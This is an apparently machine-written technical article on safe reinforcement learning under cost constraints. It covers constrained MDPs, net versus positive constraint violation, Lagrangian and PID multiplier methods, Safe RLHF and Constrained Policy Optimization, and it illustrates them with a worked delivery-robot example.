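# Safe reinforcement learning with cost constraints: the need for a safe starting policy or an unchanging environment

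## Constrained decision problems and what counts as safe learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour by trial and error. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, which measures something the designers want to limit, such as collisions, energy use or money spent in advertising auctions. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping the cost below a threshold. The usual applications are robots, self-driving cars and medical treatment. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) also includes the fine-tuning of language models, where the aim is to prevent harmful answers while keeping the helpful ones.

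An agent that learns by trial and error normally finds out which actions are costly by taking them. Some algorithms provably avoid this, but their guarantees assume either that the agent starts with a policy known to be safe or that the environment does not change while it learns. How much protection these assumptions provide depends on the definition of "safe", and researchers use several.

### The constrained Markov decision process

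Learning runs over T episodes of H steps each. At every step, the environment is in some state s, such as a robot's position, and the agent takes an action a, receives a reward and incurs a cost. The reward and cost are random, with means rₕ(s, a) and cₕ(s, a) between 0 and 1. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with transition probability Pₕ(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current step, state and action. The environment resets after each episode. A policy π gives the probability of each action at each step and state.

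Write R(π) for the expected total reward of one episode under π, and C(π) for its expected total cost. The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the problem

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ τ.

The threshold τ is the largest expected total cost per episode that counts as safe. With several costs, each has its own threshold, and a policy has to stay within all of them. The objective in some papers is to minimise a loss and in others to maximise a reward, but the difference is not substantive.

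Suppose the designers know every reward, cost and transition probability. Without the constraint, they could find the best action for each state at the last step, then at the step before it, and so on. This method fails under the constraint because the right action in one state depends on how much of the allowed cost the policy incurs in all the others. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) sets out the standard solution, which is to describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, instead of by its action probabilities.

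The occupancy measure qₕ(s, a) is the probability that, at step h, the agent is in state s and takes action a. Take a robot that turns into an alley with probability 0.5 and, once there, drives fast with probability 0.4. Its occupancy for "in the alley, driving fast" is 0.2. In terms of the policy, that 0.2 is a product of two quantities the designers have to choose, and longer episodes multiply more of them together. In terms of q it is a single number, and the totals become plain weighted sums over all steps, states and actions:

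R = Σ qₕ(s, a) rₕ(s, a) and C = Σ qₕ(s, a) cₕ(s, a).

Not every table of numbers is a possible occupancy measure. The entries cannot be negative, the entries for the first step must agree with the starting distribution, and probability must flow properly from one step to the next. The chance of being in state s at step h has to equal everything that arrives there from step h−1:

Σₐ qₕ(s, a) = Σ Pₕ₋₁(s | s′, a′) qₕ₋₁(s′, a′), where the right-hand sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′.

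These conditions, the reward and the cost limit are all linear in q, so a known CMDP is a linear program with one variable for each combination of step, state and action. Standard software solves such programs routinely. Dividing the solution's qₕ(s, a) by the total occupancy of state s at step h gives the probability that the policy takes action a there. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) studied the Lagrangian version of the problem, which replaces the fixed limit with a weighted penalty on cost. Many practical learning algorithms start from that version.

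The linear program also shows why the best policy may have to be random. With one cost limit, an optimal policy can always be a random choice between at most two deterministic policies. When two are needed, one exceeds the limit on its own and the other stays below it.

### A delivery robot

For example, a delivery robot chooses each morning whether to park, drive slowly or drive fast that day. An episode is one day with one decision, so H = 1. With a single state and a single step, the CMDP reduces to a multi-armed bandit. The cost is 1 on a day when the robot bumps into something and 0 otherwise, so the mean cost is the chance of a bump. The operator sets τ = 0.15.

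| Choice | Expected reward | Expected cost | Distance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Slow | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Fast | 0.90 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Half slow, half fast | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0 |

Here the occupancy measure is the three probabilities of parking, driving slowly and driving fast. Driving fast every day breaks the limit, so the best policy without randomness is to drive slowly every day, for a reward of 0.20. If the robot tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between slow and fast, the expected cost is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.15, exactly the threshold, and the expected reward rises to 0.55. If it parked on the days it didn't drive fast, it could drive fast 60% of the time, but the expected reward would be only 0.54. Policies that mix all three choices and have an expected cost of 0.15 earn between 0.54 and 0.55, so the fair coin is optimal.

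All of this assumes that the operator knows the table, but in the learning problem nobody does. The robot observes only the reward and cost of what it did that day, so it has to drive fast to measure how risky that is.

Regret measures the reward lost during learning. It is the sum, over all T episodes, of the gap between the reward of the best policy that satisfies the constraint and the expected reward of the policy the learner used. A robot that drives slowly for 100 days has a regret of 100 × (0.55 − 0.20) = 35. Researchers usually aim for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Regret in these problems typically grows at a rate of √T.

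Regret alone does not measure safety, and an unsafe policy can have lower regret than a safe one. For example, a robot that drives fast every day beats the benchmark by 0.35 a day because it ignores a limit that the benchmark obeys, so its regret after 100 days is −35. A guarantee on regret is therefore meaningful only alongside a guarantee on cost.

### Safe in the end, or safe all along

A designer with a good simulator may not mind constraint violations during training. The agent can crash simulated vehicles as long as the deployed policy respects the threshold. A robot that learns on a real pavement is already in use while it trains, so it has to satisfy the constraint from the start.

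Published guarantees do not always separate the two cases clearly. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that the usual regret bounds for primal-dual algorithms, a popular family based on Altman's Lagrangian form, guarantee safety only for a final mixture policy. This policy is drawn at random from all those the algorithm tried. The mixture can meet the limit on average even if many of the policies in it do not.

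Net violation adds up C(πₜ) − τ over all episodes, so an episode below the threshold cancels one above it. Suppose the robot drives fast on odd days and slowly on even days. Its cost is 0.10 above the threshold on odd days and 0.10 below it on even days, so its net violation after any even number of days is zero. Its average reward is 0.55, so its regret is also zero. Yet its policy is unsafe every second day, which is the case Müller and colleagues warn about.

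Positive violation sums only the positive part of C(πₜ) − τ, so cautious days don't offset the excess on other days. After 100 days the alternating robot has a positive violation of 50 × 0.10 = 5. Müller and colleagues call net and positive violation weak and strong regret, and *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) calls them cumulative and positive cumulative violation. Efroni and colleagues distinguish them by whether a bound permits "error cancellations". A bound on positive violation always implies the same bound on net violation, but not the reverse.

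The alternating robot is hardly worse than the optimal one. Both drive fast on about half of all days, with an expected 15 bumps in 100 days, and the only difference is that one tosses a coin and the other follows a calendar. But other schedules with the same total can be worse. A robot that drives fast for the first 60 days and parks for the last 40 also has zero net violation, yet parking later does not help the people on its route in the first two months. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that avoiding a car collision today does not repair yesterday's crash. Schedules with the bad days at the start are the main concern because learning algorithms tend to make their mistakes early.

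Even a good bound on positive violation can allow many violations. Suppose the bound is exactly √T, which allows a total excess of 100 over 10,000 days. Each fast day adds 0.10 to the total, so the robot could drive fast on 1,000 days and stay within the bound.

### What the limit applies to

So far the limit has applied to expected total cost per episode. Wachi and colleagues collect seven formulations from the literature. With discount factors left out, and the two versions of the strictest per-step limit merged into one row, they come to this:

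| Constraint | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | The mean of the episode's total cost is at most τ |
| State constraint | The mean number of steps in unsafe states is at most τ |
| Joint chance constraint | The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most τ |
| Expected cost per step | The mean cost at each step h is at most τₕ |
| Almost-sure total cost | The episode's total cost is at most τ with probability 1 |
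| Almost-sure cost per step | The cost at every step is at most its limit with probability 1 |

Some of these constraints imply others. The probability of entering an unsafe state cannot exceed the expected number of steps spent in such states. A designer who wants at most 15% of episodes to enter an unsafe state can therefore cap the expected number of unsafe steps per episode at 0.15. This cap fits the CMDP form and is much easier to handle than the chance constraint, but it can be stricter than necessary. An agent that enters an unsafe region in only 5% of episodes, but stays there for ten steps each time, has an expected count of 0.5 and violates the cap even though it satisfies the chance constraint.

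The choice of formulation can determine whether the task is possible. If the operator required the robot's cost to stay below 0.15 with probability 1, a single bump would violate the constraint. Even slow driving causes a bump on one day in twenty, so the only allowed policy would be to stay parked.

"Safe" can also mean something other than staying within a cost limit. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues list five definitions, including never reaching a state that people have labelled unsafe, and always being able to return to the states one has visited, so that every error is reversible. The episodic model takes this ability to return for granted, because each episode starts afresh whatever happened in the one before. In practice, a robot that falls down a staircase has to start its next attempt from the bottom.

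### Hard constraints on an average

Stradi and colleagues study three settings that the literature describes as having "hard constraints". In the first, positive violation may grow, but more slowly than T. In the second, it may grow only up to a constant. Only the third requires the agent to satisfy the constraint in every episode, as the phrase "hard constraint" suggests.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, use the term for the third and strictest setting, which is the sense that fits a robot on a pavement. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, write the same requirement as

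P( C(πₜ) ≤ τ for every t = 1, …, T ) ≥ 1 − δ,

and call it zero constraint violation. Their "bounded" alternative is a limit on net violation, so it does allow cancellation.

That formula involves two kinds of chance. The first is bad luck in the learner's estimates, which δ covers. With δ = 0.01, the probability that the learner ever uses an over-budget policy during the run is at most 1%. The second is variation in what happens within an episode, which δ does not cover because C(πₜ) is already an average over it. The coin-tossing robot satisfies the hard constraint every day with certainty, but it still bumps into something on 15% of days and has about a 20% chance of getting through ten days without a bump.

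Longer episodes widen the gap. If an episode has ten steps, each with a cost of up to 1, a policy that incurs no cost in 98.5% of episodes and the full 10 in the other 1.5% has an expected total cost of 0.15, so it complies. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the cost stands for. Limiting the average is probably right for scraped paintwork or battery drain, but it seems hard to justify for injuries, and a guarantee of zero violation in this literature does not mean that no injuries will occur.

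### How much room there is below the threshold

An algorithm that must satisfy a hard constraint has to choose a policy in the first episode, before it has any data. Zuo and Stradi, like Liu and colleagues, give it a baseline policy that it knows is strictly safe, though the policy may earn little reward. The algorithm also knows an upper bound on the policy's expected cost. Stradi and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret while staying safe in every episode, even in simple bandit problems.

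The input margin d is the threshold minus the baseline's known cost. If the robot's operator has tested slow driving and established a cost of 0.05, then d = 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. The margin depends on what the operator has established, so if the tests had shown only that the cost was no higher than 0.08, d would be 0.07 for the same robot on the same streets.

The Slater margin ρ is the largest distance below the threshold that any policy can reach. For the robot, that policy is parking, and ρ = 0.15. With several costs, both margins use the smallest distance across the constraints. The baseline's margin d can't exceed ρ, because the baseline is one of the available policies, but it may be far smaller. The learner has the value of d from the start, but normally not the value of ρ. Roughly, d is the room the learner has for untested actions at the start, and ρ is the room it could have with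 the most cautious policy available.

Many papers assume only that ρ is positive, meaning that some strictly safe policy exists. Müller and colleagues and most of the CMDP literature adopt this assumption, known as Slater's condition. It is much weaker than assuming a known safe baseline, because knowing that a safe policy exists does little to help the learner find one to start with.

Stradi and colleagues argue that real applications usually have a baseline, because a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint is commonly available. This is true for many machines, but it is less convincing for a car in the fast lane or a drone in the air, where doing nothing is one of the more dangerous options. Even the parked delivery robot has zero cost only by assumption in the example, since a robot parked on a narrow pavement is an obstacle for wheelchairs.

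### When every episode is alike

An environment is stationary if its reward, cost and transition distributions stay the same from one episode to the next. Outcomes can still vary, so a robot may hit a bin on Monday and nothing on Tuesday even though the odds of a collision were the same on both days. Stationarity lets a learner pool data across episodes, because a hundred days of moving slowly give it a hundred measurements of the same quantity.

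Liu and colleagues call their model "non-stationary" because the transition probabilities may differ between the steps of an episode, although the same probabilities apply in every episode. Efroni and colleagues use the term in the same way for costs and policies that depend on the step. If the pavements are crowded each morning and empty each afternoon, a robot that makes several decisions a day faces a non-stationary problem in this sense. For learning across days, the problem is still stationary, because every morning is equally crowded. It would become non-stationary in that sense too if the crowds grew from month to month.

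A different ambiguity arises in work on adversarial losses, where the rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. Stradi and colleagues describe their algorithms as suited to "general non-stationary environments", but only the rewards change. The costs in each episode are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and the transition probabilities are also fixed. Zuo and Stradi make the same assumptions. Allowing the rewards to change is a real extension for regret, but the safety problem remains stationary because C(π) depends only on costs and transitions. Slow driving stays exactly as safe if customers stop paying extra for fast delivery. But if roadworks narrow the pavement and raise the cost of slow driving from 0.05 to 0.20, the baseline exceeds the limit that same day, while its cost in the robot's records is still 0.05.

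The zero-violation guarantees of Liu and colleagues and of Zuo and Stradi thus need both assumptions. Before its first episode, the learner must have a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the threshold, and a reliable bound on that cost. At least the environment's costs and transitions must also stay fixed during learning, so that earlier measurements remain accurate.

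## Lagrangian methods, which learn the constraint by violating it

A learner can also start without a safe policy, as primal-dual algorithms do. According to Müller and colleagues, this family includes most modern deep-learning algorithms for CMDPs. These algorithms penalize cost with a weight that rises after episodes above the cost threshold and falls after episodes below it. They need little compute and often end up close to the threshold. But the penalty weight usually starts at zero, and only violations can raise it.

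### A price on cost

The price is a number λ ≥ 0, called the Lagrange multiplier. It enters the problem through the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − τ).

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks the λ that makes L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the threshold, the opponent can push L down without limit by raising λ. If the policy stays within the threshold, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which makes L equal to the reward. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the original constrained problem.

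In a CMDP, the outcome has the same value if the opponent has to fix λ first, a property called strong duality. Fixing λ first makes the problem easier, because λτ is then a constant and the policy only has to maximise R(π) − λC(π). This is an ordinary decision problem with reward r − λc at each step, so it can be solved by the step-by-step backward calculation that fails under a constraint.

Since nobody knows the right λ in advance, a learning algorithm alternates between two updates:

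πₜ = the policy that maximises R(π) − λₜ C(π)

λₜ₊₁ = max(0, λₜ + η (C(πₜ) − τ))

Here η is the step size. These methods are called primal-dual because the policy is the "primal" variable and λ is the "dual" one. Many algorithms take only a small step towards the maximising policy in each episode. If there are several costs, each has its own multiplier.

Neither update uses a baseline policy or an input margin. With λ = 0 at the start, cost has no weight at all, so the first policy is the one that would be best if there were no limit. After that, λ is a running total of past excess. As long as it has not been cut off at zero,

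λ = η × (net violation so far).

If the right price is p, the algorithm has to build up a net violation of p/η before it gets there.

### The robot's first 350 days

Suppose the delivery robot has accurate estimates of its rewards and costs, so that only λ is wrong. Driving fast scores 0.90 − 0.25λ, driving slowly scores 0.20 − 0.05λ, and parking scores 0. Driving fast scores highest when λ is below 3.5, driving slowly when λ is between 3.5 and 4, and parking when λ is above 4.

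With η = 0.1, each fast day raises λ by 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01. The robot therefore drives fast for 350 days in a row. It can expect 87.5 bumps in that time, but the limit allows 52.5, so the net violation is 35. On day 351, λ is 3.5 and the two driving speeds tie. If the robot picks slow whenever they tie, λ drops to 3.49, the robot drives fast the next day, λ returns to 3.50, and this two-day cycle never ends.

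| Days so far | Fast days | Net violation | Positive violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 350 | 350 | 35 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 675 | 35 | 67.5 |
| 10,000 | 5,175 | 35 | 517.5 |

The robot has solved the problem by the net measure, because total net violation stops growing and its daily average shrinks towards zero. But positive violation keeps growing by an average of 0.05 a day. Regret stays at about −122 because the robot keeps the surplus from its first 350 days.

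The cycle arises because no value of λ makes the robot choose the optimal policy, which is to flip a fair coin between slow and fast. When λ is exactly 3.5, every mixture of slow and fast has the same score. At any other value, either always going slow or always going fast scores highest. Only the average of the robot's choices over many days approaches the coin's even split.

A larger step size shortens the first phase but doesn't stop the cycle. With η = 1, the first phase takes 35 fast days instead of 350. With η = 50, λ jumps to 5 after a single fast day, the robot parks, λ falls back to zero, and the robot drives fast again. It still breaks the limit every second day, and it earns 0.45 a day on average instead of 0.55. Müller and colleagues saw the same behaviour in simulations on a small random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps. The standard primal-dual algorithm kept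 violating the constraint indefinitely, and changing the learning rate affected how often it oscillated but not how far.

An operator could instead start λ high. From λ = 5, with η = 0.1, the robot parks for 67 days and drives slowly for about 50 more before the cycle begins. But this only helps if the operator knows that 5 is high enough and the robot starts with an accurate estimate of parking's low cost. A real learner has to learn the cost of each action, and the algorithms that Efroni and colleagues analyse use optimistic estimates, which subtract a margin for uncertainty from each estimated cost. An action that the agent has never tried therefore appears to have a low cost, and even a high λ does little to deter it.

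### What the √T guarantees count

Efroni and colleagues proved that two algorithms of this kind keep both regret and net violation to the order of √T in an unknown CMDP. One computes the maximising policy in full each episode, and the other takes small steps. The core of the argument is short if the model is known and the policy update is exact. Write gₜ = C(πₜ) − τ for the excess in episode t, which lies between −H and H. Squaring the λ update and summing over all episodes gives

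−Σ λₜ gₜ ≤ (η/2) Σ gₜ² ≤ η T H² / 2.

The algorithm could have chosen the best safe policy π* in every episode, and π* has no excess cost, so the policy it chose must satisfy R(πₜ) − λₜ gₜ ≥ R(π*). Summing this inequality over the episodes shows that regret is at most ηTH²/2. The net violation is at most the final λ divided by η, because each update raises λ by at least ηgₜ.

Slater's condition ensures that λ cannot grow forever. A policy with margin ρ has a Lagrangian of at least λρ, whereas a policy above the threshold has one of at most H. Once λ exceeds H/ρ, the maximising policy is therefore below the threshold and λ falls. For the robot, H/ρ is 1/0.15, or about 6.7, which limits the net violation to about 68 when η = 0.1, and the actual net violation was 35.

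A small η makes the bound on violation worse and a large η makes the bound on regret worse. With η proportional to 1/√T, both bounds grow as √T. The proof needs a strictly safe policy to exist, but the algorithm never has to identify it. The proof also needs π* and the margin to be the same in every episode. If the costs change, the running total in λ reflects conditions that no longer hold, so some methods for changing environments reset it.

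The bounds allow offsetting, which Efroni and colleagues believed was a property of the method and not just of their proof. Their other two algorithms solve a linear program in each episode and achieve a √T bound on positive violation. A linear program can return the fair coin directly instead of alternating. But the programs get large: with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, one version has about 200 million variables and the other 200,000. A policy that works from camera images has no table of states from which to build such a program. It remained an open question whether an efficient primal-dual algorithm could bound positive violation.

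Müller and colleagues answered this question in 2024 by adding two terms to the Lagrangian: a small bonus for random policies and a small penalty that pulls λ towards zero. The bonus favours mixtures, which damps the swings. If both terms have a weight of 0.01, the robot settles on a steady policy that drives fast about 68% of the time, but its expected cost is about 0.185, still above the limit. Removing that error requires a smaller weight, which damps the swings more slowly. The resulting bound on positive violation is of order T^0.93, which is barely sublinear. Halving the bound on average violation per episode takes well over 10,000 times as many episodes. In their simulations, Müller and colleagues set the parameters by hand because the values from the proof need too many episodes to show a benefit.

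*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reduced the rate to √T by letting λ jump between two values. It is zero when the optimistic cost estimate is within the limit and (H + 1)/ρ otherwise, which is 13.3 for the robot. The policy changes only gradually, so if the robot's chance of driving fast drifts above one half, the full penalty pushes it back while the excess is still small. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats such "bang-bang" jumps as a defect and proposes a multiplier rule that avoids them.

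The algorithm of Stradi and colleagues doesn't need a safe policy, but it does need the value of ρ, which is how far the safest policy's cost lies below the threshold. It is hard to see how an operator would know ρ in practice without knowing a safe policy. The robot's operator knows that ρ = 0.15 only because a parked robot incurs no cost, and anyone who knows that could start with the robot parked.

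*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the strongest bound on positive violation so far. Its algorithm keeps the two extra terms and also tightens the threshold by a safety margin that shrinks over time. It bounds positive violation by a constant, up to logarithmic factors, in exchange for regret of order T^(5/6). Liu and colleagues had earlier used a margin in OptPess-PrimalDual to bound net violation by a constant.

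That constant still includes violations from the start of learning. At first, the safety margin can be so wide that no policy meets the stricter threshold, and the proof assumes the worst possible violation in those episodes. The experiments used the margin multiplied by 10⁻⁵ because the theoretical value was too conservative. The near-zero violations reported are therefore evidence for the general design, but the algorithm tested is not quite the one the theorem covers.

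### PPO-Lagrangian and PID control

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard method for training a neural network policy in small, capped steps. PPO-Lagrangian adds the multiplier λ to PPO, so an action counts as better than average only if its extra reward exceeds λ times its extra cost. PPO-Lagrangian became a common baseline partly because it requires only a small change to the code. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits its popularity to Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from 2019, and its successor Safety-Gymnasium.

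The swings showed up in these tasks too. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the usual λ update is what engineers call integral control, since it reacts only to the accumulated error. A PID controller, the kind found in thermostats and cruise control, adds two terms:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost).

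With K_I = 0.1, K_P = 10 and K_D = 0, the excess of 0.10 on a fast day immediately adds 1.0 to the robot's λ, so λ reaches 3.5 after 250 days instead of 350. The robot still alternates afterwards, because its choice jumps from one extreme to the other however λ moves. A neural network policy changes more gradually, so the controller can damp its oscillations. Stooke and colleagues reported that their method achieved the best results on Safety Gym at the time and was less sensitive to settings.

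Later tests are less favourable, though several come from authors with a rival method. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and a plain multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), the violation rate of a PID method on one car task ranged from 51% to nearly 100%, depending only on the derivative setting K_D. *LOCU* (2026) found that only a narrow range of settings kept the costs steadily near their limits on a task with several constraints.

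Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran a larger comparison without a new algorithm to promote. They used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four in navigation and four in running speed, with two cost limits each. They compared the plain update, PID control and a fixed λ chosen from a sweep of 25 values between 0.1 and 10. Each setting had ten random seeds and 35 million time steps, and the whole study took 2,480 training runs. The average costs in the navigation tasks were:

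| Task | Limit 10, plain update | Limit 10, PID | Limit 25, plain update | Limit 25, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 9.6 | 4.1 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| Goal | 9.1 | 27.5 | 25.5 | 30.8 |
| Button | 7.8 | 15.6 | 26.7 | 24.9 |
| Push | 8.9 | 10.7 | 25.4 | 20.4 |

The plain update met the cost limit of 10 in all four tasks but the limit of 25 in only one. PID control met the limit of 10 in one task and the limit of 25 in three. Some of the violations are well within the variation between seeds, but PID control's cost of 27.5 against a limit of 10 is not. In that task, PID control also earned more than three times the return of the plain update, 22.3 against 6.6, so a ranking by return alone would favour the unsafe policy. Spoor and colleagues conclude that neither update is consistently better and that the result depends on the limit. They tested only one PID setting, with K_D at zero, so the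 comparison is weak evidence about a well-tuned controller.

These figures are averages over the last 5% of training, so they show whether the final policies are safe. Even by this lenient measure, both methods often violate the constraint. The table excludes violations earlier in training, which would matter most for a robot learning on a real pavement.

### Safe RLHF

Early violations matter less when training language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a reward model on comparisons of answers for helpfulness and a separate cost model on comparisons for harmlessness. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), PPO then maximises the expected reward subject to a limit on the expected cost, while λ is adjusted alongside and a further term keeps the language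 model close to its original version. During this training, the cost model scores harmful answers and no user sees them, so the developer mainly needs the final model to be safe.

Limiting only the average cost is a more serious weakness here. In the formulation in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the cost of an answer can be negative, so very harmless answers can offset harmful ones. With a threshold of zero, nine answers with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 9. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists two successors that change the constraint: HC-RLHF replaces the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

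The basic method is still in use. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs PPO on reward minus λ times cost, with publicly available reward and cost models. Other successors still limit the average cost but try to stop the swings. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) adds a corrective step to both updates so that the final model converges, not only the average of the models produced during training.

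*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. For the robot, a fixed penalty on all cost would fail, because no single λ selects the fair coin. A fixed penalty on only the cost above the threshold would work, since any rate above 3.5 makes the fair coin the best policy. But someone has to choose that rate without knowing the table, and a cost model trained on comparisons has no natural units to guide the choice.

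## Policy updates that start feasible and stay feasible

Lagrangian methods correct a policy after it has broken the limit. Another family of algorithms restricts the updates instead. The learner starts from a feasible policy, meaning one that satisfies the constraint, and each update must produce another feasible policy.

### The induction and its missing first step

Write πₖ for the policy after k updates. The learner usually runs each policy for many episodes to estimate its reward and cost before updating it. The safety argument is a proof by induction:

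- Safe start: C(π₀) ≤ τ.
- Safe step: if C(πₖ) ≤ τ, then C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ τ.

If the starting policy is safe and each update preserves safety, every policy the learner runs is safe. An algorithm can be designed to make safe updates, but the safe starting policy has to come from outside the algorithm.

Suppose the delivery robot chooses only between slow and fast, and each update can change its chance of driving fast by at most 0.1. If it starts by driving slowly every day, its expected cost rises by 0.02 per update, from 0.05 to 0.15 after five updates. It then chooses its speed by a fair coin flip, which is optimal, and it continues to do so without the swings of the Lagrangian robot.

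If the robot starts by driving fast every day, its cost is 0.25, and the safest nearby policy has a cost of 0.23. The rule "pick the best feasible policy nearby" then fails because no nearby policy is feasible. The designer can add a fallback rule that lowers the cost until the policy is feasible again, but the robot runs five unsafe policies on the way. At 100 days per policy, the positive violation is 30.

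The safe starting policy also has to involve some risk. Most of these methods estimate each update from the current policy's episodes, and a robot that always drives slowly collects no data on driving fast. It might instead start by driving fast on 5% of days, at an expected cost of 0.06. The operator then has to know that this mixture is safe, not just that driving slowly is safe. Algorithms that explore with explicit confidence bounds handle untested actions differently.

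The safe step also depends on costs and transitions staying the same between measuring πₖ and running πₖ₊₁. Roadworks that start in between could make the robot unsafe even if its policy didn't change.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Guaranteeing a safe step is hard because the learner has to judge the new policy's cost before running it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, showed how to do this approximately for neural network policies. They use discounted totals, in which a cost incurred n steps into the episode is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the total is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

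The learner first measures C(πₖ). It then estimates the cost advantage A(s, a) of each action, which is the extra total cost to expect if the agent takes action a once in state s and follows πₖ afterwards, compared with following πₖ throughout. The surrogate, a stand-in for the new policy's cost, is

C(πₖ) + (average of A(s, a)) / (1 − γ).

The average is over the states that πₖ visits and the actions that the new policy would take there, so the surrogate is inaccurate if the new policy visits different states. For example, if the new policy turns into a crowded alley twice as often as πₖ, the surrogate still weights the alley by how often πₖ turned into it. This error does not arise for the one-decision robot, because its choice on one day does not affect where it is the next.

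Achiam and colleagues proved that the error is at most a constant times the square root of the average KL divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. Adding this bound to the surrogate gives an upper limit on the true cost, so any update that keeps the sum below τ is safe. A feasible current policy always qualifies because its average advantage and its divergence from itself are both zero. The update therefore always has a solution, "as long as π₀ is feasible".

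This update is provably safe, but the constant is so large for γ near 1 that the policy would barely move. The algorithm that Achiam and colleagues propose for practical use, CPO, drops the error term. It maximises the average reward advantage while keeping the surrogate cost at or below τ and the average KL divergence at or below a fixed radius κ. The policies within this radius form the trust region. The worst-case cost after an update is then

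C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ τ + √(2κ) γ A* / (1 − γ)²,

where A* is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.01 and A* = 0.1, the extra term is

√0.02 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001 ≈ 140.

Since no policy can have a total cost above 100, the bound rules nothing out. The value chosen for A* already favors a tighter bound, because a cost advantage can in principle be close to 100. κ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller to reduce the extra term to 1. The bound is more informative for short horizons. With γ = 0.9, the extra term is 1.3 and the largest possible cost is 10. Actual violations may be much smaller than the bound, but the theorem does not guarantee zero violation.

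The working version of CPO also approximates reward and cost as linear in the network's parameters and the KL divergence as quadratic, then shortens the step until the estimated constraints hold. If no policy in the trust region satisfies the linearised constraint, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost without considering reward. CPO includes this step to repair bad updates. The step also allows CPO to start from an unsafe policy, but then the induction no longer applies. Achiam and colleagues also tighten the constraint by adding a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state.

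"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its algorithm, CPO, on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit in all the tasks, while a primal-dual method often overshot or undershot the limit. In one task, the primal-dual method seemed safe for about 350 iterations, until the four-legged robot learned to run and the cost spiked.

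These results support CPO as a practical method, but they do not prove that its updates are safe. *ProSh* (2025) argues that trust-region methods in general are not provably safe, even late in training. Errors in the learned costs can also cause violations. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses underestimated costs with an algorithm that keeps a memory of unsafe states and adds a cost for getting near them.

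### A cost allowance for every state

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single limit on total cost with an allowance L(s) for each state. They call L a Lyapunov function, after the functions that engineers use to prove that physical systems are stable. It has to meet two conditions:

- L(starting state) ≤ τ.
- In every state s, the baseline's expected cost in s plus the expected allowance of the next state is at most L(s).

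Any other policy that meets the second condition in every state is safe too. Its expected future cost never exceeds the current state's allowance, so its expected total cost from the start is at most τ. The condition in each state restricts only that state's action probabilities, so the learner can again choose actions state by state, which is impossible with a single limit on the total.

The learner constructs L by adding a share of the input margin d, for each step still to come, to the baseline's expected remaining cost from each state. For example, if the robot makes ten decisions a day with τ = 1.5, driving slowly has a total expected cost of 0.5 and leaves d = 1.0. Splitting d evenly lets each decision raise the expected cost by up to 0.1 over the baseline's, which is enough for the robot to toss the fair coin every time. If the baseline were unsafe, d would be negative and there would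 be no margin to divide among the steps.

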